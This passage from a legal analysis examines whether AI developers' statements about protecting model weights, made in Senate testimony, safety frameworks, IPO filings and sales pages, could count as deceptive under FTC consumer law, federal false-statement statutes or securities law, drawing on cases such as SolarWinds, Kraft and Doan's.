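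Facebook asked the court to dismiss the case and also invoked the District's anti-SLAPP law, which lets a defendant seek early dismissal of a suit over speech on public issues. Muslim Advocates (2021) replied that that law's exemption for commercial speech covered the executives' statements. The D.C. Attorney General supported the suit, arguing that the consumer law applies to all consumer goods and services, whether a company sells, leases or otherwise transfers them.

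Law Street Media's *Judge Hears Dismissal Arguments in Muslim Advocates’ Consumer Protection Complaint* reported that the judge denied the anti-SLAPP motion as moot while the motions to dismiss an amended complaint were still pending. That ruling did not decide whether testimony can deceive consumers, and Muslim Advocates' page about the case lists no later ruling. The suit therefore shows that lawyers are willing to argue that testimony can deceive consumers, but it isn't a precedent for that argument.

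State governments have had more success against Meta, Facebook's parent company, but this does not settle the question. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) says Meta was penalized for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. The article does not link any of the penalties to testimony, so the verdict is evidence only about public statements.

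In a separate case, dozens of states sued Meta in 2023 and quoted its executives' testimony in their complaint. No jury decided whether that testimony was deceptive. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August 2026 that ended a trial and resolved nearly every state's claims (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

The District of Columbia's attorney general is suing Zuckerberg personally over Cambridge Analytica, and in May 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case. In the passage quoted in MLex's *DC judge denies Zuckerberg's bid to dismiss DC Cambridge Analytica suit* (2026), she reasoned that the District had alleged enough to show that he contributed to misrepresentations about privacy and users' control of their data. A chief executive who helps to mislead customers may therefore have to defend a lawsuit personally, but the judge's reason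 concerned what Facebook's users, rather than Congress, had been led to believe.

### Three ways to use the same testimony

An enforcer could treat testimony as the deceptive statement, as evidence of what the company knew, or as the origin of a claim the company later made to customers. Altman's sentence about Microsoft can illustrate all three if we assume, for the sake of argument, that in May 2023 another company also had a copy of the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and that OpenAI's security staff knew this.

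The FTC would probably lose a case based on the testimony alone. Altman was addressing senators about legislation, and the sentence appeared deep in a long written statement. OpenAI would invoke its right to petition and argue that hardly any customers were likely to have read the sentence, let alone chosen a chatbot because of it.

Suppose an OpenAI salesperson had told a bank, in different words, that only OpenAI and Microsoft held the weights. The FTC would base its case on the statement to the bank and use Altman's testimony as evidence. The testimony would show that senior people at OpenAI had considered who held the weights, and a note from someone who had checked his draft might show that they knew the answer was wrong. The right to petition wouldn't necessarily keep this evidence out. In the *Pennington* case, the Supreme Court said a trial judge could admit evidence of protected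 lobbying if it helped to show the purpose and character of other conduct.

Anthropic's submission to the White House could be useful in the same way. If, that month, the company had told a customer its weights were safe from foreign governments, the FTC could ask why it was also telling the White House that laboratories needed much better security.

Finally, the salesperson might have copied Altman's sentence into the bank's security questionnaire. It would then be an express claim to a buyer, and its earlier use in Senate testimony would not make it immune. An enforcer may not need the testimony at all if the company has already made the same claim in its customer documents. For example, Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that Anthropic had changed its terms of service to bar companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they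 operate. Anyone challenging that claim, which concerns access to Claude and not weight theft, could start with the terms.

The copy of Altman's testimony on OpenAI's website is a harder case, because its security section tells "customers and other stakeholders" that they can review the company's controls and audit reports through an online portal. OpenAI clearly expected some customers to be interested. But the page is labelled as testimony and dated June 2023, so a reasonable reader would take it as a description of the company at that time. OpenAI has since rented computing power from companies other than Microsoft, so parts of the testimony may no longer be accurate. A customer who relied on it today would have overlooked the date, unless a current sales page linked to it as an explanation of how OpenAI protects its models.

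### Laws against lying to the government

Federal criminal laws deal more directly than consumer deception law with a company that lies to officials. The Justice Department enforces them, and each ordinarily carries a prison sentence of up to five years.

| Law | Where it applies | What prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1001, false statements | Matters before federal agencies; for Congress, mainly administrative filings and committee investigations or reviews | The speaker knowingly and willfully made a materially false statement or concealed a material fact |
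| 18 U.S.C. 1621, perjury | Statements under oath | The speaker willfully stated something material that they did not believe |
| 18 U.S.C. 1505, obstruction | Agency proceedings and congressional inquiries | The speaker corruptly influenced or obstructed the proceeding, or tried to |

A false statement is material under Section 1001 if it could naturally influence the decision of the officials who receive it. A lie about the security of model weights would be material if it could have persuaded the White House to drop a proposed rule, even if no customer ever heard it. The speaker also doesn't have to be under oath, so the law can cover a written answer to an agency's request for comment.

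The federal false-statements statute applies more narrowly to statements made to Congress. A witness who lies to a committee investigating a theft of model weights clearly risks prosecution. The risk is less certain at a hearing on whether to pass a new law, because the defence could argue that the hearing was neither an investigation nor a review. If the witness was under oath, prosecutors could charge perjury instead.

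Prosecutors must prove the speaker's state of mind beyond a reasonable doubt. They may also have trouble with answers that are true but misleading. In Bronston v. United States (1973), the Supreme Court threw out the perjury conviction of a businessman who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account and replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Court held that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question. If a senator asked an AI executive whether anyone outside the company could copy its model weights, and the executive replied that the company encrypts them, the answer might not be perjury even if a contractor held the key. If the same answer appeared on a sales page, the FTC would judge it by the net impression it gave consumers.

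## Investor materials

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks to its business in its stock market filings, but it has no general duty to do so on a sales page or before a Senate committee. Some of AI developers' franker published statements about the theft of model weights are therefore in these filings. But companies write the filings for investors, and a different agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), protects them.

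### Who had filed by December 2026

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion, and Anthropic went public in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, known as an S-1, on 1 June. OpenAI filed confidentially a week later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but no public version appears to have followed by early December. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been public for years and file annual reports with the SEC.

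### Warnings about theft

SpaceX warns of "compromise of valuable intellectual property including source code, model weights, and other assets" on pages 40 and 41 of its *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement. The warning appears in the risk factors, where a company lists dangers to its business. SpaceX expects governments and corporate spies to keep attacking its systems and sometimes to break in, and it gives no assurance that its controls will detect or contain an attack.

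SpaceX adds that such incidents have happened before, but the passage covers everything from phishing to software failure, so a reader can't tell whether anyone has taken model weights. That matters because a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet on roughly this ground. Alphabet had told them its risk factors had not materially changed, even though it had already found a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network.

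Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October. In it, the company described its weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, and warned that it could lose business if it failed, or even appeared to fail, to keep foreign state actors away from its technology (Zhou, *The China Clause*, 2026). More broadly, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (SecurityWeek, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026).

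None of these passages states that the weights are safe. As Wang (2026) explained for Reuters, US securities law requires companies to disclose risk factors, which inform investors of possible problems and shield the company from later liability. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to list even dangers they consider remote, rather than play them down.

### Claims of protection

Anthropic's prospectus, the part of the registration statement that goes to investors, also contains at least one claim about how the company has protected its weights. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by more than a month for a new model so that it could strengthen its safeguards against weight theft. Evidence could prove this claim false.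 If the real cause had been a shortage of chips, Anthropic would have misled investors about its computing supply as well as its security.

In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described what may be the same delay. The company had moved pre-training from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

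A customer could reasonably take the delay as a sign that Anthropic cares about security, since waiting is expensive. But the delay also suggests that in November the company did not think its protection was good enough for the next model. Amodei's remark about January, like OpenAI's promise to minimize risks sufficiently, leaves the company to judge its own progress.

### Why the FTC leaves investors to the SEC

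The wording of Section 5 does not exclude investors, and companies that issue shares are not on Congress's list of exempt businesses. The FTC enforced the first major federal securities statute, the Securities Act of 1933, for about a year, until Congress created the SEC in 1934 and gave it the job. Investors have since had their own agency, disclosure rules and rights to sue, so the FTC has had little reason to involve itself in share sales.

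Courts have mostly discussed the overlap between Section 5 and securities law in cases about state consumer laws, because many states modelled those laws on Section 5 and their judges look to federal practice. In *Lindner v. Durham Hosiery Mills* (1985), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that North Carolina's law did not cover securities transactions. It found no case applying Section 5 to one, and doubted that the legislature had meant to add another layer of supervision, with triple damages, to an already detailed body of securities law. North Carolina's supreme court agreed within months, in *Skinner v. E.F. Hutton*.

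The Ninth Circuit reached the same result for Hawaii in *Spinner Corp. v. Princeville Development Corp.* (1988). Hawaii's legislature instructs courts to consider how the FTC and federal judges interpret Section 5. The Ninth Circuit, too, found no practice of applying the section to securities, and it noted that most courts had declined to apply similar state laws in securities cases.

Neither decision settles what the FTC may do, because both courts were interpreting state statutes. The lack of earlier cases reflects how the FTC has chosen to use its power and doesn't establish the limits of that power.

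Some states do apply their consumer laws to securities. Arizona's supreme court did so in *State ex rel. Corbin v. Pickrell* (1983), under a consumer fraud statute that covers sales of "intangibles". Massachusetts's highest court followed the majority view in 1985, holding that the state's consumer law did not cover securities, and the legislature responded two years later by adding them.

The FTC has also acted against a company whose product was arguably both a service and a security. In July 2023 it sued Celsius, a failed cryptocurrency lender, for falsely telling customers that their deposits were safe. The SEC sued the same day, alleging among other things that Celsius's interest-paying accounts were unregistered securities. The FTC treated the account holders as consumers of a financial service. A share in an AI developer is harder to describe as a consumer service, because buying it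 doesn't give the investor access to a chatbot. A court would probably leave a dispute over such a share to securities law, and the FTC would gain little by arguing against that.

### The reasonable investor

The securities law test resembles the consumer test but concerns a person deciding whether to buy, hold or sell a security. A false statement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court has added that the statement must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information, so a court considers what the public already knew.

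| | Consumer deception under Section 5 | Securities law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view counts | A consumer acting reasonably | A reasonable investor |
| What makes a statement material | It is likely to affect a choice of, or conduct toward, a product | A reasonable investor would probably consider it important, given the total mix of information |
| State of mind | None required | Intent or recklessness for the general fraud rule; negligence for some SEC claims about the sale of securities; none for the company if buyers sue over a false registration statement |
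| Who can sue | The FTC | The SEC and, for many claims, investors |

The state of mind investors must prove depends on where a developer makes the statement. If Anthropic had misdescribed the training delay in its registration statement, investors who bought those shares could sue the company even if the mistake was honest. If the same error appeared in Amodei's essay, they would generally have to show that he knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They would also have to prove a loss.

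Congress gave companies some protection in private lawsuits for predictions and plans that carry meaningful warnings, but not for those made in an initial public offering. A security pledge in a company's first prospectus is therefore more exposed than the same pledge in a later annual report, although courts may still protect a well-qualified pledge under a separate doctrine that judges developed.

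The security of a model's weights should matter more to an investor than to a typical subscriber. The developer's ownership of the weights complicates a consumer case, but shareholders own part of the developer. If a competitor gets a copy of a model without paying to train it, shareholders lose some of the advantage they paid for, even though customers' chatbots still work.

### The SolarWinds case

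*SEC v. SolarWinds* is probably the best guide to whether investors can complain about a security claim that a company wrote for its customers. Hackers who the US government says worked for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' software for managing computer networks. As many as 18,000 customers installed the updates before the attack became public in December 2020.

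Since late 2017, SolarWinds had kept a "Security Statement" on its website, mainly for customers. The company said there that it followed a recognized security framework, built its software securely, monitored its network, required strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs needed. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. It alleged that staff knew much of the statement was untrue, that many employees had administrator rights they did not need, and that the password to one server was "solarwinds123".

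SolarWinds argued that the statement was meant for customers and so could not have deceived investors. In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan disagreed. Investors could read the statement on the company's public website, so it was part of the total mix of information. He let the fraud claim proceed based on the passages about passwords and access. He considered those passages clearly material to investors because the company's revenue depended on selling software to customers who cared a great deal about security.

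The judge dismissed most of the rest of the case. He considered SolarWinds' praise of its own commitment to security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts to be puffery. The SEC had also argued that the company's risk factors were too generic, but he found that SolarWinds had warned investors starkly enough that hackers might break in undetected. He also dismissed the SEC's claims about the company's first announcement of the attack.

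The ruling came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume the SEC's allegations were true, and the SEC never proved them at trial. In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims, saying it did so at its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the present SEC may be reluctant to bring a similar case. Shareholders can still sue on their own, however. In 2022 SolarWinds agreed to pay $26 million to settle a suit its shareholders had brought in Texas after the attack.

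If other courts follow Engelmayer, a developer's safety framework will count as a statement to investors once the developer's shares trade publicly, even if it was written for someone else. Anthropic's list of ten controls resembles the passages about passwords and access that survived, since the company either has each control or doesn't. A general remark that the company takes security seriously is closer to the podcast statements, which he dismissed. A listed developer that knowingly claimed a control it didn't have could face a securities case even if the FTC couldn't show that any customer was likely to read the claim.

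### Whether a filing can mislead customers

Arguing that a statement written for investors deceived customers is much harder than arguing the reverse. Investors can be harmed by a false statement they never saw, because the price of a widely traded share generally reflects public information, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). A lie that raises the share price can therefore harm everyone who pays it. The price of a chatbot subscription doesn't work this way, so a subscriber who never opens a prospectus pays the same monthly fee whether the security claims in it are true or false.

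Some people will read a prospectus as investors and then act as customers. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares in its offering for retail investors. Some of them presumably use Claude. One of these investors might read about the delayed training in the prospectus, conclude that Anthropic is unusually careful, and move her small firm's work to Claude. If the claim about the delay were false, the FTC could argue that it had misled her as a consumer. The argument is sound but would apply to few people, because few small investors read a prospectus closely, and fewer still would choose software on that basis.

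The FTC has a stronger argument when the buyers are companies. A bank that plans to depend on a supplier for years may well read the supplier's filings to check its solvency, and see the security claims there. If a salesperson copied a paragraph from the prospectus into the bank's security questionnaire, that paragraph would also be a claim to a buyer, as would a copied sentence of Senate testimony.

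In a risk factor about Starlink, its satellite internet service, SpaceX warns that failing to comply with its public privacy policies "and other statements" could bring enforcement actions. The warning concerns customers' personal information, so SpaceX is not admitting anything about model weights, but the company clearly thinks regulators can enforce statements that are not advertisements.

### A candid warning beside a confident sales claim

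A filing is more useful to the FTC as evidence about a claim made elsewhere. For example, a developer that sells a chatbot to hospitals could write on its sales page, "No foreign government can steal our models," and then disclose in a prospectus published the same month that state hackers target its weights and that it might not detect a theft. The developer could also disclose there that hired testers copied a file of weights off its servers in the spring and that nobody noticed for nine days.

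The FTC would compare the registration statement with the sales page. The spring test is the most valuable part of the registration statement because it is a fact that contradicts the sales page. The developer could not easily blame an uninformed marketing department, since its chief executive, finance chief and most of its directors have to sign the registration statement. Their signatures would help show that the company had no reasonable basis for the sales claim.

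The evidence would be weaker without the spring test, because nearly every large company warns investors that hackers might succeed, even if its security is excellent. Wang found a similar gap in SpaceX's filing, which described orbital data centres as unproven and possibly unprofitable while Elon Musk was promoting them with great confidence. Such a gap doesn't show that either statement was dishonest. A general warning in the prospectus would be consistent with the hospital page if the developer had written only "We work hard to protect our models" there. But the developer wrote that no foreign government can steal them, which is hard to reconcile with even a routine warning.

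The developer would probably answer that it had disclosed the risk publicly. That is a reasonable defence against investors, because the law expects them to take account of the prospectus. SolarWinds used much the same argument to defeat the claim about its risk factors. But its warnings did not defeat the claim about its false web page, even though investors were the alleged victims.

The defence is weaker against a hospital, whose purchasing manager read the sales page and had no reason to look for a correction forty pages into a share prospectus. A manager who did read the prospectus before signing would know the truth, but the FTC judges the claim by its likely effect on hospital buyers as a group, and most of them would have seen only the sales page. The developer could have avoided the problem by repeating its sentence about state hackers on the sales page or by deleting the claim.

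## Whether weight security matters to buyers' choices

A deceptive claim has to be material to buyers' choices, and many buyers have probably never thought about model weights. The hospital's purchasing manager read a false express claim that nothing on the sales page corrected, but the FTC could still lose the case if hospitals don't care whether anyone steals a developer's model.

In a 1999 ruling on back-pain pills, the FTC explained that a material claim must be an important factor in the purchase but need not be the only one or the most important. A claim about weight theft could therefore be material to a hospital that chose its chatbot mainly on price, if security was also important to its choice.

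### What the FTC can presume

Under its 1983 statement, the FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with implied claims that the seller meant to make. It also presumes materiality if the seller knew, or should have known, that the claim was false, because the seller presumably wanted the claim to have an effect. Claims about health, safety or a product's central characteristics are usually presumed material too.

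A developer's statement that a second employee must approve access to its weights is an express claim, so it is presumed to matter to buyers. A vaguer statement needs more support. If a launch post called a model "ready for the most sensitive work", the FTC would want evidence, such as an internal message, that the marketing staff meant to suggest protection against foreign spies.

The safety category offers limited help in showing that weight security matters to buyers. The FTC's example is Firestone's tires, whose failure would endanger the buyer, while the theft of a model mostly endangers other people. Weight security is also not a central characteristic of a chatbot, because people don't subscribe to one so that its developer will guard the weights. The FTC's example of a claim about a central characteristic is that only one company's air conditioners could be relied on to cool a room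 on extra hot, humid days, and cooling is the reason people buy an air conditioner.

The FTC would therefore rely mainly on the presumption that express claims are material. It borrowed the reasoning from the Supreme Court, which assumed that a business promotes what it believes will interest consumers, unless something distorts its decision to advertise. That assumption makes sense for a sales page, where a company uses limited space for whatever sells. It makes less sense for a safety framework, because a developer that lists its controls because it signed the Seoul pledge, or because California or the European Union requires a framework, hasn't shown that it thinks customers are interested. The 1983 statement makes no exception for such documents, but a court could reasonably give the presumption less weight.

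The FTC's commissioners had a similar argument in 2015 over Nomi, whose technology let shops track visitors through their phones. Nomi's privacy policy said that people could opt out on its website or in shops using the technology, but the shops offered no way to opt out. The majority presumed that the promise was material because it was express. In a letter to a member of the public, the FTC (2015) added that people who read the promise might have waited to opt out in a shop, or avoided shops that used Nomi.

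Wright (2015), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Joshua D. Wright*, thought the evidence had rebutted the presumption. According to Hogan Lovells' *FTC's latest settlement reminds companies to mind any gap*, 3,840 people visited Nomi's website after *The New York Times* wrote about the company, and 146 of them opted out, a rate of 3.8 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for online advertising that tracks people's behaviour. Wright concluded that people who wanted to opt out had managed to, so the false promise about shops made no difference to them. The majority replied that the figure was not reliable evidence and rejected the comparison with online advertising.

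ICLE, a law and economics think tank, complained that the FTC had "all-but abandoned the materiality requirement" by extending the presumption to privacy policies. That is too strong, since someone who reads about tracking can at least act on the information. The complaint would be stronger against a case based on a safety framework, because it is less clear what an ordinary subscriber would do on learning that a developer had exaggerated its server security. Nomi settled, so no court ruled on the dispute.

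### How Kraft and Novartis tried to rebut it

A company can rebut the presumption by producing enough evidence to support a finding that buyers didn't care. The FTC called this "not a high hurdle" in the 1999 ruling. The presumption then no longer applies, and the FTC weighs all the evidence, including the facts that created the presumption. Two companies took this argument to appeals courts, and both lost.

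In the early 1980s, Kraft was losing customers to cheaper imitation cheese slices. It responded with advertisements saying that each Kraft Single was made from five ounces of milk, and linked the milk to the calcium that children need. But processing removes about 30 percent of that calcium, and most imitation slices had about as much as Kraft's. The FTC found that Kraft had falsely implied that a slice contained as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and more than most imitations. The Seventh Circuit upheld the decision in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Flaum, 1992). The FTC had presumed that the comparison with imitations mattered to buyers, because company documents showed that Kraft meant to make it. For the comparison with milk, it relied instead on evidence about buyers and Kraft's own conduct.

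The other case concerned Doan's, a brand of back pain pills owned by Ciba, which later became part of Novartis. For eight years, Ciba advertised that Doan's was made for back pain and contained an ingredient that Advil, Tylenol and Bayer lacked. Both statements were true, but together they implied that Doan's worked better, which no study had shown. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FTC's finding in *Novartis Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (Henderson, 2000).

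| Evidence | Kraft Singles, from Flaum | Doan's, from the FTC | Possible equivalent for weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What buyers value | 71% called calcium extremely or very important in deciding to buy Singles | Three of the four features people rated highest concerned how well a pain reliever works | Buyers who name protection against model theft as a reason for their choice |
| Price | About 40% above imitation slices | 66% above the same size pack of Tylenol in 1992 | A higher price for a better-guarded copy of the same model |
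| The company's conduct | An executive credited the wording for the first growth in four years; Kraft kept it despite repeated warnings | Ciba kept advertising after its tests showed that 30 to 45% of people took the ads to mean Doan's was better | Messages from sales staff saying that a security claim won customers |
| The company's own survey | 1.7% would stop buying Singles if told about the lost calcium | About 7 of 35 people gave answers suggesting that the claim mattered | Customers who would leave if told that a control was missing |

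Kraft argued that people might care about calcium without caring whether a slice contains 70 or 100 percent of the calcium in the milk. Flaum thought the FTC could reasonably infer that people who cared about calcium would also care about that difference, and expert witnesses agreed that shoppers would prefer the slice with more. The inference was fair for cheese, but Kraft's distinction is a good one and could help an AI developer more, because buyers who say that security matters to them may be thinking only of their own data rather than the model's weights.

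Novartis argued that the advertisements didn't matter because Doan's had gained little or no market share. The FTC replied that many things affect market share, and that the test is how a claim would probably affect people who saw and believed it. Henderson added that a material claim doesn't become immaterial because the advertising failed. An AI developer therefore couldn't win just by showing that its subscriber numbers stayed flat after it published a false claim.

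The company also cited research in which about half of consumers thought no pain reliever worked better than another for back pain. The FTC answered that the existence of "some hardened cynics" doesn't free a company to deceive everyone else.

The 7 of 35 figure came from a survey by Jacob Jacoby. He showed 142 people one Doan's advertisement and asked whether it would influence them to buy the product. He then asked only the 35 who said it made them more likely to buy what about the advertisement had that effect. The FTC objected that people may find a commercial dull and still care about a claim in it, and that Jacoby had recorded only one reason from each person, although a purchase can have several.

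Still, the FTC accepted that Novartis had produced enough evidence to rebut the presumption. The FTC won because it had plenty of other evidence that people buy painkillers they think work. If a developer rebutted the presumption about weight security, the FTC might have much less other evidence that security matters to buyers.

In both cases the FTC also made the first decision itself, after a trial before its own administrative judge, and the appeals courts deferred to its findings. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) cancelled an FTC order against Intuit, which had advertised tax software as free, and held that the agency cannot decide deceptive advertising claims in-house. Kelley Drye's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FTC’s Cease-and-Desist Order Against Intuit* (2026) explains that the court traced such claims to the old law of fraud and deceit, which belongs in federal court. The ruling binds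 only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. If other circuits follow it, the FTC will have to persuade a judge that buyers care about weight security, without deference to its own finding.

### What a customer could lose in a theft

Customers have a reason to care about weight security if the same systems protect their own data. Developers may use the same staff accounts, cloud provider and monitoring team to protect their weights and their customers' files. An intruder who could copy a model might well be able to read customers' conversations too.

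Some companies also pay a developer to customise a model by training it further on their own documents. This produces another set of weights, which may hold much of the project's value. If the developer keeps those weights on the same servers as its own, a promise to protect model weights also covers something the customer paid to create.

A developer could answer that fewer controls protect both weights and customer data than it seems. Anthropic limits outgoing traffic to slow down anyone copying files of several terabytes, but a client's contracts might fit into a few megabytes, so the limit might not protect them. A rule that two people must approve access to weights doesn't determine who can read a customer's chats. The FTC would need evidence of which controls protect both. The argument that weight security matters to buyers is strongest for customers with customised models. It also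 applies to businesses that send confidential material through an API, if the evidence shows that the same controls protect that material. It applies to an ordinary subscriber only if the developer encouraged her to think that security for the weights also protected her conversations.

The best argument that weight security doesn't matter to buyers is that a chatbot subscriber would still get the full service if the model's weights were stolen. In most of the FTC's familiar cases, by contrast, customers got less than the seller promised, such as weaker encryption or less calcium.

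The theft of a model's weights can put some customers at risk. Someone with a stolen copy can search it for weaknesses in private, as often as they like, and then use what they find against businesses that rely on the original. A bank that uses the model to spot fraudulent payments has good reason to worry, because criminals could test frauds on the copy until one got through. The theft probably changes nothing for a student who uses the same model to revise for exams.

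### Buyers who care how a company behaves

The student may still dislike the idea of paying a careless company. The FTC accepts such preferences, whether or not they are sensible. This rule can also work against the agency, because a real difference between two products is not material if buyers don't care about it.

The FTC cites the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Algoma Lumber Co* (1934) for this rule. Lumber companies on the Pacific coast had sold a type of yellow pine as "California white pine". A lower court thought customers had lost nothing because the wood was nearly as good as real white pine. The Supreme Court disagreed about the wood and said the practice would have been wrong even if the two woods were equally good. It said buyers are "entitled to get" what they choose, even if they choose out of caprice, fashion or ignorance. A year earlier, in *Royal Milling*,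 the Court had recognised that people may prefer a product because of who made it. Both cases, like the Winsted case, concerned unfair competition.

In *Kwikset* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to locks. Buyers complained that Kwikset had falsely labelled its locks "Made in U.S.A.", but did not allege that the locks were faulty or overpriced. The court let them sue, reasoning that people who would not have bought a lock with an honest label had paid more than the lock was worth to them. It wrote that "processes and places of origin matter" to some consumers, and gave kosher meat and diamonds that had not financed a war as examples. In March 2025, a federal judge took the same approach to truffles that were called "Truffettes de France" but came from Canada. According to *Canadian-origin “Truffettes de France” are plausibly misleading* (Tushnet, 2025), the buyers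 could have a claim even if the company used the same recipe and charged the same price in both countries.

Diamonds are the closest comparison to model weights. A diamond looks the same whether or not its sale paid for weapons, but some buyers don't want to contribute to violence against strangers. A chatbot subscriber might likewise not want to support a developer whose carelessness could let a hostile government get a dangerous tool. In *Kwikset*, though, the court decided only who can sue under California law, and it had to assume that the buyers' account of their motives was true. The FTC would have to show that a reasonable number of AI buyers really have this preference.

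The FTC itself polices claims about where products come from. In April 2026 it announced several "Made in USA" cases, including one against TouchTunes, which sells electronic dartboards. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Launches Made in the USA Enforcement Sweep* (2026), TouchTunes did the final assembly in the United States but used foreign chips, cameras and screens. It agreed to pay $625,000. Three settlements totaled $867,743, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Made in USA Sweep Ahead of America's 250th Anniversary* (2026). Some players evidently want to know where a dartboard's camera came from, even though they probably can't tell for themselves.

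Patriotism is one reason people care about "Made in USA" labels. In March 2026 President Trump ordered the FTC to give priority to cases about false labels, out of concern that manufacturers were misleading "patriotic consumers" (Schneider and Thompson 2026, *Trump Administration Directs Federal Trade Commission to Prioritize Made in USA Enforcement*). Someone who pays extra for an American lock might also avoid an American AI company that lets foreign spies copy its models. A hospital or a defence supplier might have a formal policy against buying from such a company.

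But the comparison with "Made in USA" labels has an important weakness, because lawmakers have already decided that those labels matter. In a 2024 case over Bigelow tea, the company offered a survey in which the label had no effect on purchases, while the buyers' expert calculated that customers had paid extra for it. A jury would normally resolve that conflict, but the judge held that false claims of American origin are material as a matter of law because the legislature had specifically banned them (Tushnet, 2024, *Plaintiffs win partial summary judgment on falsity/materiality*). The FTC has a rule on "Made in USA" labels but no comparable rule on model weights, so it would have to prove that claims about weight security matter to buyers.

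Ordinary shoppers also understand what "Made in USA" means. In July 2025 the FTC's chairman cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that American manufacture played a part in their purchases (National Law Review's *Ferguson Issues Statement on "Made in the USA" Month* (2025) reprints his statement). The Week's *The FTC is pushing back against false 'Made in the USA' claims* notes that the FTC did not identify the poll, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But probably far fewer than 61 percent of chatbot users could explain what model weights are.

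### Buyers who choose models with public weights

Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have published the weights of capable models, and many businesses build products on them. If the FTC accused a developer of deception, the developer could argue that customers don't care about weight theft, since so many of them choose models whose weights anyone can download.

This is a good reason to doubt that all AI buyers care about weight security, but it doesn't rule out that some do. A false kosher label harms people who keep kosher, even though millions of others eat meat that isn't kosher. In the Doan's case, the FTC needed to show only that the claim would mislead a significant minority of consumers and matter to the people it misled.

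A company may also choose a model with public weights because it cares a great deal about security, since it can run the model on its own machines and never send confidential documents to the developer. Its choice shows that it values control of its own data more than keeping the weights from other people, but not that it would ignore a developer's false promise about protecting secret weights from theft.

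The argument that weight security doesn't matter to buyers fits some of them very well. Suppose a small software firm sends each request to whichever model is cheapest that day, and half of those models have public weights. The firm's choices would give the FTC very weak evidence that buyers care about weight security. A defence contractor that refuses to use models with public weights, partly because its adversaries can study them, would provide much stronger evidence.

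### Evidence about AI buyers

AI companies have supplied some useful evidence themselves. Anthropic warned investors that it could lose business over foreign state actors. Like the Kraft executive's message, this warning suggests that the company thinks its customers care about the issue. But the warning also covers risks other than stolen weights, such as foreign customers getting around Anthropic's restrictions, and, like other risk factors, it doesn't show how likely the company thinks the loss is.

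OpenAI presumably maintains its online portal for audit reports because some customers want to see them. Here too, the customers may mainly be checking how OpenAI protects their data. Neither example shows whether customers care about weight security specifically, as distinct from other kinds of security.

A general survey on trust in AI suppliers would have the same problem. If 80 percent of corporate buyers called security essential, the FTC would want to use that figure as it used the 71 percent in Kraft's case. But in Kraft the FTC had to infer only that people who care about calcium also care how much they get. Here it would have to infer that buyers who want their own files protected also want the developer to protect its model, which is a much larger step.

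A better survey would offer buyers pairs of imaginary suppliers that differed in price, accuracy, data protection and weight security. If the researchers varied each feature independently and asked which supplier people would choose, they could estimate how much each feature mattered and how much more buyers would pay for better weight security. Actual prices are a poor guide because the most expensive models are usually the most capable. In the Doan's case the FTC could compare the prices of different packs of pills, but AI developers don't normally sell the same model at two prices with different levels of weight security.

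The best evidence that weight security mattered to the buyer in an individual sale is probably the security questionnaire, which many large companies send to suppliers before they sign. If a bank asks who can copy the model's weights, rejects a vague answer and writes the final answer into the contract, the developer would find it very hard to argue later that the subject didn't matter to the bank. The 1983 statement cites a legal rule that fits this situation, under which a fact can be material if the speaker knows that this particular listener is likely to consider it important, even if most people wouldn't.

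A question on a standard form is weaker evidence that weight security matters to the buyer. Some forms run to hundreds of questions, and the person who sends one may not read every answer. The FTC would want to know whether the bank scored the answer, whether a bad answer could have lost the developer the sale, and whether the question was about weights at all, rather than something like the encryption of customer records.

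The FTC could also look at whether customers leave after reports of weak security. It could compare cancellations at OpenAI and Anthropic before and after the December 2026 reports that both were vulnerable to state hackers, and compare both companies with developers that the reports did not mention. It would have to allow for price changes and new models released in the same weeks, which might easily have a larger effect.

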